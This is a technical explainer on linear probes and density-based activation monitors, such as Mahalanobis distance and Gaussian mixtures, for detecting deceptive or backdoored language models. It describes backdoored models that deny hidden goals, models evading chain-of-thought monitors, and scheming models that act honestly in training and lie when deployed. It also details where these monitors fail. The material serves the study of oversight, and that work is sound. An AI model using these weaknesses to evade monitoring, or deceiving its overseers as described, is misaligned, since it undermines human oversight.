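# Density-based activation monitors and linear probes for detecting deceptive internal states

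## What the two kinds of monitor read and what they are asked to find

An activation monitor is a small program that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing text and flags cases that may deserve a closer look. The two main kinds are linear probes and density monitors. A linear probe learns one direction that separates labelled good examples from labelled bad ones. A density monitor learns what the numbers look like in normal use and flags whatever is improbable. Google DeepMind already uses probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Much of the research aims for something more ambitious: detecting when a model is producing output meant to mislead, even if the text gives no sign of it.

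A second model can instead monitor the text, but this works only as far as the text is informative. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that the team trained to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal. When questioned, the model kept denying it unless the prompt contained a password. Reading a model's written reasoning helps somewhat, though perhaps less than it used to. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model could evade monitors of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. The FAR.AI team argues for looking inside the model because it cannot, in their view, keep a false story consistent across many situations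 without representing the truth somewhere in its computation. This argument is plausible for sophisticated deception but, as the team acknowledges, much weaker for a model that has simply learned to answer "no" to a certain question.

### From many vectors to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector per token, often several thousand numbers long, and each layer adds its result to that vector before passing it to the next layer. These vectors are the activations, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A 500-token response from a model with 80 layers produces 40,000 of these vectors, which a monitor has to reduce to a single number.

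The designer first picks which layer to read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, read middle to late layers in six models because they reasoned that features relevant to safety have emerged by then, but the vectors have not yet become specialized for choosing the next word.

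Monitors also differ in which tokens they use and how they combine them. The simplest rule keeps only the last token's vector, since the model has by then processed everything before it. Mean pooling scores every token and averages the scores, while max pooling keeps the highest score. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a trained query vector scores each token, a softmax function turns those scores into weights that sum to one, and a linear classifier takes the weighted average as input.

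Published comparisons of these pooling rules disagree. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect conversations with a potential for serious harm, in which the evidence is spread over the whole text. They found that mean and attention pooling did well, while the last token consistently did badly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that max pooling did worse than the last token in every case and that mean pooling made no significant difference. But that study fitted its directions at the last token and then applied them at all positions, so it mainly shows that a direction learned at one position does not carry over to all the others. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where averaging can dilute a harmful passage that fills a small part of the text, so they designed probes that keep the highest-scoring token instead.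 A published result therefore applies to a monitor with a particular layer and pooling rule. Chen and colleagues, for instance, read only the final token of each response, so their monitor can detect something that happens midway only if it still affects the activations at that token.

### The linear probe and the density monitor

Suppose the pooling is done and one vector x remains. A linear probe computes

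score(x) = w·x + b

where w is a learned direction, b is a constant, and w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. To find w and b, the developer collects texts labelled good (0) or bad (1), runs them through the model, and adjusts the values until the score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, predicts the labels as well as possible. In use, the developer sets a threshold and acts on whatever scores above it. Since the model has computed the activations anyway, the extra cost is tiny: McKenzie and colleagues put it at about a millionth of the cost of monitoring with another language model.

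The main difficulty in training a probe is getting labeled examples. These must show what the probe is meant to detect, or something similar enough that the same direction detects both. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their training examples. They point out that a developer must decide in advance which concepts to monitor and prepare data for each, which leaves a blind spot for any concept nobody thought of.

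A density monitor dispenses with bad examples. The developer collects a trusted set, meaning examples on which the model is assumed to behave normally, and fits a probability density p to the activations they produce. The score is

score(x) = −log p(x)

so that it rises as the vector becomes less probable; with natural logarithms, a thousandfold drop in density adds about 6.9. The simplest choice of p is a single Gaussian, for which the score grows with the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread. One practical difference from the probe is easy to overlook. For a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the token vectors or the token scores, because the arithmetic comes out the same. For a density monitor these are two different detectors.

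Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, express the contrast between trained safety classifiers and detectors of unfamiliar data as two questions, "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" In their example, a model calls external functions. In the training data, the calls always succeed and are labeled safe. Later a call fails, and the model tells the user that it succeeded. The classifier has learned that function calls are harmless and misses the lie, while the detector of unfamiliar data flags it. However, the unfamiliar element is the error message, and an honest report of the same error might well have looked just as unfamiliar.

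So the trusted set has to cover normal use, including unusual cases. Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 safe examples per model, but when they tested one of their detectors on two kinds of harmless text missing from that set, its false positive rate on benign data ranged from 12% to 92% depending on the model, until they recalibrated it with a small labelled sample. Feng and colleagues include harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili in their benchmark to measure this kind of error, and suggest adding such material to the training data once someone has checked it. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the labelling that the density monitor was supposed to avoid.

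### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection connects density monitors to deception. A density monitor that only flagged unusual inputs would have little to do with deception. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model has computed but does not include in its output.

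In Christiano's example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show. Usually the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is still there. But if a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with a camera, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The proposal is to find the normal reason on a set of cases free of tampering, then check whether it still explains the output in each new case. This method doesn't require a list of possible tricks beforehand.

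The general version involves a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, and a dataset D on which f varies for ordinary reasons. Given a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f on D those ordinary reasons explain. An input counts as an outlier if the model processes it abnormally, however ordinary or strange the input itself is.

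ARC wanted a formal account of what it means to explain a model's behaviour, and said it did not yet have an adequate one. A density monitor substitutes a test that is easier to compute. It checks whether an activation lies where activations normally lie, rather than whether the normal reasons explain the output. Activations reflect the topic and wording of the text as well as what the model is doing with it, so an unusual topic can raise the score even when the processing is normal. Abnormal processing can also leave the activations in a familiar region, where the monitor misses it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, consider this second weakness serious enough to stop using activations. They keep the trusted set, but measure whether the model's losses on trusted examples and on the new input move together under small changes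 to the model's weights.

### Four targets

Papers on these monitors report success at detecting several different things, and the results are not interchangeable.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The experimenter planted the trigger, so they know which examples are bad. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. The attacker is the user, and the model typically complies openly and need not try to mislead them.

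The third target is a switch to a different reasoning rule. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned a character such as Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one such as Bob. Their trusted set held easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test set held hard questions with new Alice-like and Bob-like names. An earlier version of the task used only the two original names, so a detector could score well just by recognizing which one appeared. On some questions both rules give the same answer, so the detector has to separate the cases by what happened inside the model, which brings this set-up closer to Christiano's vault than a typical backdoor is. The name in the prompt is still a cue, however, and Johnston and colleagues describe their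 anomalies as faulty heuristics, not as intentional deception.

Strategic deception is the fourth target and the source of most of the worry. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes mistakes and conditioned responses. For example, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably acting on a trained reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Role-play is harder to classify. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a model honesty benchmark in which it was a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. The model assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady gaze, as if writing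 a story. The benchmark would count that answer as dishonest, but it is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

Researchers test detectors on the first three targets in place of the fourth, strategic deception, mainly because strategic deception is hard to label. Testing a detector requires examples with reliable labels, and labeling strategic deception requires knowing what a model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such examples. Keenan and colleagues give the same reason for using backdoors. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean case in which two different mechanisms drive the output and anyone can check whether a method tells them apart. Jailbreaks also matter in practice, and researchers can collect many of them.

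A result on a stand-in for strategic deception is useful only to the extent that the two have something in common internally, and there is no strong reason to assume they do. Smith and colleagues observe that a detector that caught every instance of strategic deception might fail on trained reflexes. It would be more dangerous if a detector caught trained reflexes but missed strategic deception. Some benchmarks try to test for strategic deception more directly. Feng and colleagues have separate test sets for jailbreaks, deception about function calls and scheming. But their scheming examples are conversations in which the assistant's written reasoning shows that it is aware of being evaluated, so a monitor could do well on them by reacting to those words. Smith and colleagues raise this problem for any labels that come from written reasoning.

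The trusted set may also include scheming, a problem that backdoor experiments barely test. ARC imagines a model that pursues its own goal and answers honestly throughout training because it has concluded that this is how to survive, then decides to lie once deployed. Its honest answers were already part of the scheme, yet they are among the examples that define "normal". Christiano hoped that the decision to lie would still change which mechanism drives the output. That may be right, but backdoored models are only loose evidence for it, because the only thing hidden in them on clean inputs is a dormant trigger.

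### AUROC and recall at a fixed false positive rate

Most papers summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use. A better guide is recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of bad examples that score above a threshold chosen to flag, say, 1% of good examples.

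A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most bad responses at a low false positive rate. Suppose it ranks 100 good responses and 10 bad ones by score. Two bad responses come first, followed by five good ones that are harmless but peculiar, then the other eight bad ones, and finally the remaining 95 good ones. Two bad responses outrank all 100 good ones and eight outrank 95, so the AUROC is (2 × 100 + 8 × 95) / 1,000 = 0.96. A 1% false positive rate allows one false alarm, and at that rate the monitor catches only two of the ten bad responses. At 5% it catches all ten. The detection rate at 1% is low because of the five peculiar good responses, which are the kind a density monitor tends to score highly.

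Real detectors behave in much the same way. The figures below, from Chen and colleagues, are averages over harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. The one-class SVM also uses only safe data and learns a boundary around it.

| Monitor | Model | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | LLaMA3-8B | 0.972 | 0.905 |
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaMA3-8B | 0.913 | 0.409 |
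| Mahalanobis distance | Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.641 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 0.458 |
| One-class SVM | Ministral-8B | 0.829 | 0.694 |

On Ministral, the method with the clearly lower AUROC catches 50% more bad cases. AUROC can also be misleading for probes. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

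Even a 1% false positive rate is high when bad cases are rare. Suppose a service handles a million responses a day, of which 100 are bad. A monitor with 43% recall at that rate would catch 43 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 230 would be a real case. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such a probe alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose using it as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a slower and more expensive check.

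## How the Mahalanobis detector works

The Mahalanobis detector is a density monitor that models activations with a single Gaussian. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the underlying distance in 1936, and researchers still use the detector as a baseline for newer ones. The computation takes a few lines of code, but the hard part is estimating how activations normally vary, which takes far more data than estimating their mean.

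### From trusted activations to a score

Suppose a developer runs n trusted texts through the model and keeps one activation vector for each, x₁ to xₙ, with d numbers per vector. The developer first computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ:

μ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

Σ = [(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − μ)(xₙ − μ)ᵀ] / n

Σ is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other entry shows how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The squared distance of a new activation x is

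D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. Multiplying by the inverse is the many-dimensional version of dividing by the variance. With only one dimension, D is simply the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

D² is also a log-likelihood in disguise. For a Gaussian density p,

−log p(x) = ½D² + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π

and only the first term depends on x. (The determinant, det Σ, is a single number for the overall volume of the spread.) Ranking activations by D² therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their improbability under the fitted Gaussian. If real activations are not Gaussian, D² is still a distance, but it may no longer reflect how rare an activation is.

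Another way to write the score shows what it is sensitive to. Any covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Call the variance along the i-th direction λᵢ, and the distance of x from the mean along it lᵢ. Then, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write it,

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

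A step from the mean along a direction with variance 0.01 adds a hundred times as much to the squared Mahalanobis distance as a step of the same size along a direction with variance 1. So the detector magnifies movement in directions where normal data barely vary. This makes sense for catching anomalies, but those small variances are the hardest to estimate.

### A worked example

Take two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. For a point (a, b) the formula becomes

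D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The point (1, −1) has D² = 3.8/0.19 = 20, so D is about 4.5. For (2, 2), D² = 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 and D is about 2.1. The Gaussian density at (1, −1) is therefore about 2,700 times lower than at (2, 2), even though (1, −1) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (1.4 compared with 2.8). Each coordinate of (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is unusual because one coordinate is above its mean while the other is below. The variance along that direction is only 0.1, compared with 1.9 along the direction in which both coordinates rise together.

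An anomaly along a single direction is much harder to detect when activations have thousands of dimensions, as real ones do. For Gaussian data with d dimensions, D² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so normal scores would have a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. An anomaly that moves the activation by k standard deviations along one direction adds about k² to D². A shift of five standard deviations would be obvious if we knew which direction to check, but it adds only 25 to D², well within the normal variation. The shift has to be about 15 standard deviations to lift an average activation above the 99th percentile of normal scores. The detector works better when an anomaly affects many directions.

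Bad examples in the trusted set make detection even harder. Suppose 1% of the set comes from a hidden behaviour that pushes activations far out to the same place along one direction. These examples inflate the measured variance along it, so that direction can never add more than 99 to their D², however far out they lie. In the case above, 99 is roughly one standard deviation of normal scores.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

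At 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. With n examples, the data can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so a thousand examples leave at least 3,097 directions in which the measured variance is zero. The true variance in those directions isn't zero, but the sample is too small to show it. The estimated Σ therefore has no inverse, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

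Even with more examples than dimensions, the covariance estimate can be inaccurate. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) explains that the largest measured variances tend to be too large and the smallest too small. D² divides by these variances, so the ones that are too small inflate it. For Gaussian data with twice as many examples as dimensions, the examples used to fit the detector have an average D² of d, the number of dimensions, while new normal examples average about 2d. A developer who set the threshold using the fitting data would therefore flag nearly every normal input.

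The best-known repair is shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, replaced the measured covariance with a weighted average:

Σ* = (1 − α)Σ + αmI

Here I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), m is the average variance per direction, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Each variance λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm, while the directions stay the same. None of the new variances is zero, so the inverse exists even with far more dimensions than examples. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes this as a compromise between an unstable estimate that is right on average and a stable but possibly badly biased one. Ledoit and Wolf gave an explicit formula for computing α from the data without assuming a particular distribution.

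Shrinkage seems to help most when examples are scarce. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), where the task is to spot user requests outside the known categories, it did especially well with five and ten examples. But the Ledoit–Wolf formula picks α to estimate Σ well, while the detector uses Σ⁻¹. Inverting the shrunken matrix usually doesn't give the best available estimate of Σ⁻¹, according to *A shrinkage estimation for large dimensional precision matrices using random matrix theory* (2012). *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013) notes that the Ledoit–Wolf method works best when the true variances are not widely spread or when there are many dimensions relative to examples.

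Heavy shrinkage also removes the sensitivity that motivated using the Mahalanobis distance. At α = 1, the Mahalanobis distance ranks activations exactly as ordinary distance does. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a covariance for six features from 150 rows of data, and for one model and task the formula gave α = 0.79, close to this limit. The final measure was −0.147 with the Mahalanobis distance and −0.149 with the ordinary one.

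There are simpler repairs. The Mahalanobis detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* adds a constant to every variance before inverting, which works much like shrinkage except that the developer has to choose the constant. A diagonal covariance keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all correlations to zero, so that it needs only 4,096 numbers instead of 8.4 million. Projection on principal components keeps the few directions with the largest variance and computes the distance within them. In the worked example, these choices change which point looks more anomalous:

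| Covariance used | D of (1, −1) | D of (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Shrunk with α = 1/3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Diagonal | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| First principal component only | 0 | 2.1 |

The diagonal version misses the broken correlation, and the projection makes (1, −1) look perfectly normal. Projection can still be reasonable, since the discarded directions may contain only noise. Ren and colleagues found in 2021 that the 120 highest-variance directions of an image classifier held nearly all the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz compared many image models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) and found no general rule. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, others needed most of the directions, and at least one did best mainly with the low-variance ones.

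Choosing the repair that catches the most anomalies requires known anomalies, which this detector is meant to do without. *When Normality Shifts* (2026), on detecting faked speech, avoids this by choosing two versions before examining any labelled results, one with 128 principal components and one with the full space, and reporting both.

### Three variants and the faults they correct

A single Gaussian is a poor fit when normal activations form separate clusters, perhaps one for code and another for conversation. Suppose half of the trusted data lies around −5 along one direction and half around +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 5.1 in that direction, so an activation at 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score even though there is almost no trusted data there.

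Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, gave each class c of an image classifier its own mean μ_c:

D_c²(x) = (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ (x − μ_c)

The score is the smallest D_c² over all classes. Σ_w measures the spread around the class means, and all classes share it. In the example, the activation at 0 is now five standard deviations from the nearest mean. Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by noting that a Gaussian model with a shared covariance gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax classifier. This makes the assumption plausible, though a classifier of that form can have features that are far from Gaussian. In one 2018 comparison, the detector caught 90.9% of unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of familiar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

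Conversations with a language model don't come sorted into classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted a single Gaussian, without labels, to activations from the Qwen3 language models, averaged over tokens. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests sorted by what the user wants, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar kinds of request rose from 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter model. On a second test, which involved telling one collection of texts from others, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.951 at all three model sizes tested. A single Gaussian can therefore be enough without classes, at least for recognizing an unfamiliar topic or source. Where it isn't, a mixture model can be used to look for clusters without labels.

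The relative Mahalanobis distance deals with the crowding described earlier, in which thousands of uninformative directions drown out a few informative ones. Ren and colleagues subtract the distance under a second Gaussian, fitted to all the trusted data regardless of class:

RMD_c(x) = D_c²(x) − D₀²(x)

The score is again the smallest value over the classes. Up to constants, this is a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the activation is under the Gaussian for class c with how likely it is under the Gaussian for the data as a whole. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly identical and their contributions cancel. In the experiment with 120 informative directions, this raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. With BERT, an early language model, the AUROC on CLINC150 rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After the team fine-tuned BERT on the task, though, the plain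 distance did just as well (0.979 against 0.976).

This correction is harder to use in a monitor for language models. If the trusted set has only one class, the two Gaussians are the same and the score is zero for every input, so the developer needs either multiple classes or a separate set of background data. The subtraction can also cancel real anomalies. An activation a hundred standard deviations out, along a direction in which the classes don't differ, barely changes the relative score. That loss may not matter for recognizing unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, which was Ren and colleagues' goal, but it matters more for mechanistic anomaly detection, where abnormal processing might show up in such a direction.

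The third fault concerns the length of the activation vector, meaning its size ‖x‖ and not the number of tokens in the text. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many image models this length varies much more than a Gaussian would allow. Long vectors got high anomaly scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black or single-coloured images often produced short vectors and passed as normal. The remedy is to divide every vector by its own length,

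x̂ = x / ‖x‖

and to compute the mean, the covariance and all later scores from x̂. Over 44 models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as normal fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on average. All but three of the models improved.

Normalisation also hides some anomalies. It makes (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5) the same point, so the detector misses an anomaly that only makes a vector longer. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide by ‖x‖ raised to an adjustable power β, where 0 leaves the vector unchanged and 1 gives it unit length. They choose β from the geometry of the normal data, without using any anomalies. Averaged over twelve image models, the detector accepted 37.2% of unfamiliar images as normal with β = 0, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen value. For two of the models, full normalisation made the detector about three percentage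 points worse. These differences are modest and come from image models. A developer can check whether scores depend on vector length in a language model by plotting one against the other on held-out trusted data.

### Choosing tokens and layers

The Mahalanobis distance needs one vector per text, and the covariance depends on how the developer computes that vector. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, so a covariance fitted to long responses is too narrow for short ones, and an ordinary short response can look anomalous. Barkley and colleagues saw something similar with a second density detector, fitted to averages over complete requests. When they applied it to the beginning of a request, the scores were unstable until enough tokens had accumulated.

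Scoring each token separately and keeping the highest score avoids the averaging, but it makes longer normal responses more likely to be flagged. If each normal token had an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a normal response of 500 tokens would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one that did. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using the highest score from each whole response, and probably set separate thresholds for short and long responses.

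The last layer is a common choice but often a poor one. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) tested BERT-era text classifiers and found that the last layer was rarely the best, and that the best layer varied with the kind of unfamiliar text. This is a problem for a density monitor because finding the best layer requires examples of what the monitor should catch. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector, selects eight layers using a set of jailbreaks that shares no prompts or attack templates with its test set. The layers are therefore not tuned to the test set, but choosing them still depends on known attacks.

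The alternative is to compute a distance at every layer and combine the distances. Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum and learned the weights from validation examples, which usually included anomalies. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) argues that this biases a detector towards the anomalies in the validation set. A plain average needs no anomalies, but in Darrin and colleagues' tests its mean AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the last layer alone. They reached an AUROC of 0.94 by treating the list of layer scores as a new data point and running a second anomaly detector on it, an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a point from the others.

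A likely reason for the poor result of the plain average is that distances have different scales at different layers, so that one or two layers can dominate. *When Normality Shifts* rescales them first:

(D − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The score is the average of these values over four layers, with no weights to learn. The medians and spreads come from the same data as the covariance, and distances on those data tend to be too small, so held-out data would be safer. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances from several blocks of a model without this rescaling and finds that intermediate layers improve on the last one, so plain averaging can work. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language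 Models* (2026) instead treats the layer scores as a small vector with its own covariance, which is much easier to estimate because it covers a few dozen layers instead of thousands of coordinates.

### Setting the threshold

The last step is to set the score above which the monitor flags a response. The developer could calculate this threshold if activations were Gaussian and Σ were known exactly. At 4,096 dimensions, 99% of normal scores would then be below about 4,310. Neither condition holds in practice. Müller and Hein found many more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts, and errors in the estimated covariance can double the scores of fresh normal data.

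The developer splits the trusted set, fits the mean and covariance on one part, scores the held-out part, and uses those scores to set the threshold. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile. A bad Gaussian fit makes the monitor miss more anomalies, but it doesn't change the false positive rate, because setting the threshold uses only the order of the held-out scores. If near-copies of the same text end up in both parts, the held-out scores will be too low.

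The held-out part has to be fairly large. With 1,000 examples, only about ten lie above the 99th percentile, and the true false positive rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 examples, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. For a target of 0.1%, a threshold set from 1,000 examples would depend on a single example, which is too few to be reliable. How low the target should be depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

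These ranges also depend on future inputs resembling the held-out ones. When a service adds a new language or tool, the developer has to reset the threshold using a fresh, checked sample of normal use.

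## Mixture models, flows and other density estimators

A single Gaussian fitted to separate clusters of activations gives low anomaly scores to the empty space between them. The table uses the earlier example, with clusters at −5 and +5, to compare the anomaly score −log p(x) under the single Gaussian with the score under an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one per cluster.

| Activation | Single Gaussian | Mixture of two |
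|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 14.1 |

Under the single Gaussian, any threshold that flags an activation at 0 also flags every other activation. Under the mixture, the density at 0 is about 130,000 times lower than at 5.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture with K components has the density

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

where the weights π₁ to π_K sum to one and N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ. Close to cluster k, one term dominates and the score is approximately

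½D_k² + ½ log det Σ_k − log π_k + constant

This is the Mahalanobis distance to that cluster, with a penalty if the cluster is spread out or rare.

Fitting a mixture is harder than fitting one Gaussian because nobody knows which component each activation belongs to. With the memberships, one could compute each component's mean and covariance directly. With the means and covariances, one could work out the memberships. Expectation–maximisation alternates between the two:

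1. Guess the weights, means and covariances. A common starting point is K-means, which sorts the data into K groups by distance to the nearest group mean.
2. Expectation: for every activation x, compute the responsibility of each component, r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k) / p(x). This is the probability that x came from component k under the current guess.
3. Maximisation: set π_k to the average responsibility of component k, and recompute μ_k and Σ_k with every activation weighted by r_k(x).
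4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood of the data stops rising.

Suppose four activations lie at −6, −4, 4 and 6, and the starting guess is two equally weighted components with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 3. The right-hand component starts with a responsibility of 0.79 for the activation at 6, 0.71 for the one at 4, 0.29 for −4 and 0.21 for −6. Its mean therefore moves from 1 to 2.6. After six rounds the means are −5 and 5 and both standard deviations are 1.

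No round lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can settle on a poor solution, so several starting points are worth trying. A component can also shrink onto a single activation, where its density grows without limit, unless the developer sets a minimum variance.

Flexibility causes another problem if the trusted set contains bad examples. Suppose again that a hidden behaviour accounts for 1% of the set and pushes activations to one distant region. A mixture with a spare component may give that behaviour its own cluster. Activations in that cluster are then penalised only for its low weight, which adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the score.

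Full covariance matrices make an ordinary mixture model impractical for high-dimensional activations. At 4,096 dimensions, a mixture with 1,000 components has 8.4 billion covariance entries, more than the weights in an 8-billion-parameter language model, and each component needs more than 4,096 activations of its own to estimate its covariance. Diagonal covariances need far fewer entries, but they miss activations that are unusual only in how their dimensions correlate.

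### Mixtures of factor analysers

A factor analyser is a compromise between a full and a diagonal covariance. It assumes that the coordinates within a cluster vary together in only a few ways:

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here z holds a few independent standard Gaussian numbers, say ten, the matrix W_k turns them into movements of the activation, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The covariance of the cluster is then

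C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is diagonal and, in the version below, the same for all clusters. With ten factors, a component needs about 45,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. Computing a distance requires inverting only a 10-by-10 matrix, along with the diagonal one.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted such mixtures to activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The mixtures had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, with ten factors per component. They trained each mixture on 100 million single-token activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They initialised it with K-means on a sample of 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent on −log p(x) rather than by expectation–maximisation.

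Some of the resulting clusters were broad, such as one covering film genres. Others were narrow, such as one centred on the word "National", whose factors separated uses such as sports leagues from committees and congresses. Adding components made Gemma's clusters increasingly narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000 components. In a sample of 670 clusters, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so it may take several Gaussians to cover one concept.

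Shafran and colleagues measured how well these mixtures locate particular variables inside the model and steer its output, but did not test them as monitors. In one of the location experiments, the cluster centres alone worked about as well as the full mixture for facts about places, such as continent or language. But for a variable that tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, removing the variation inside clusters reduced accuracy on Gemma from 80% to 39%. A monitor that recorded only the nearest cluster would therefore probably miss some of what the model is doing.

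One of these mixtures could be used as a monitor without further training, since the quantity minimised in training is already the anomaly score. However, the clusters are narrow, and if they form around individual words, an unusual word may well raise the score more than a lie told in common words.

### Flows, autoencoders and local outlier factor

A normalising flow doesn't need clusters. It learns an invertible function f that turns activations into vectors z with a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x is

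log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

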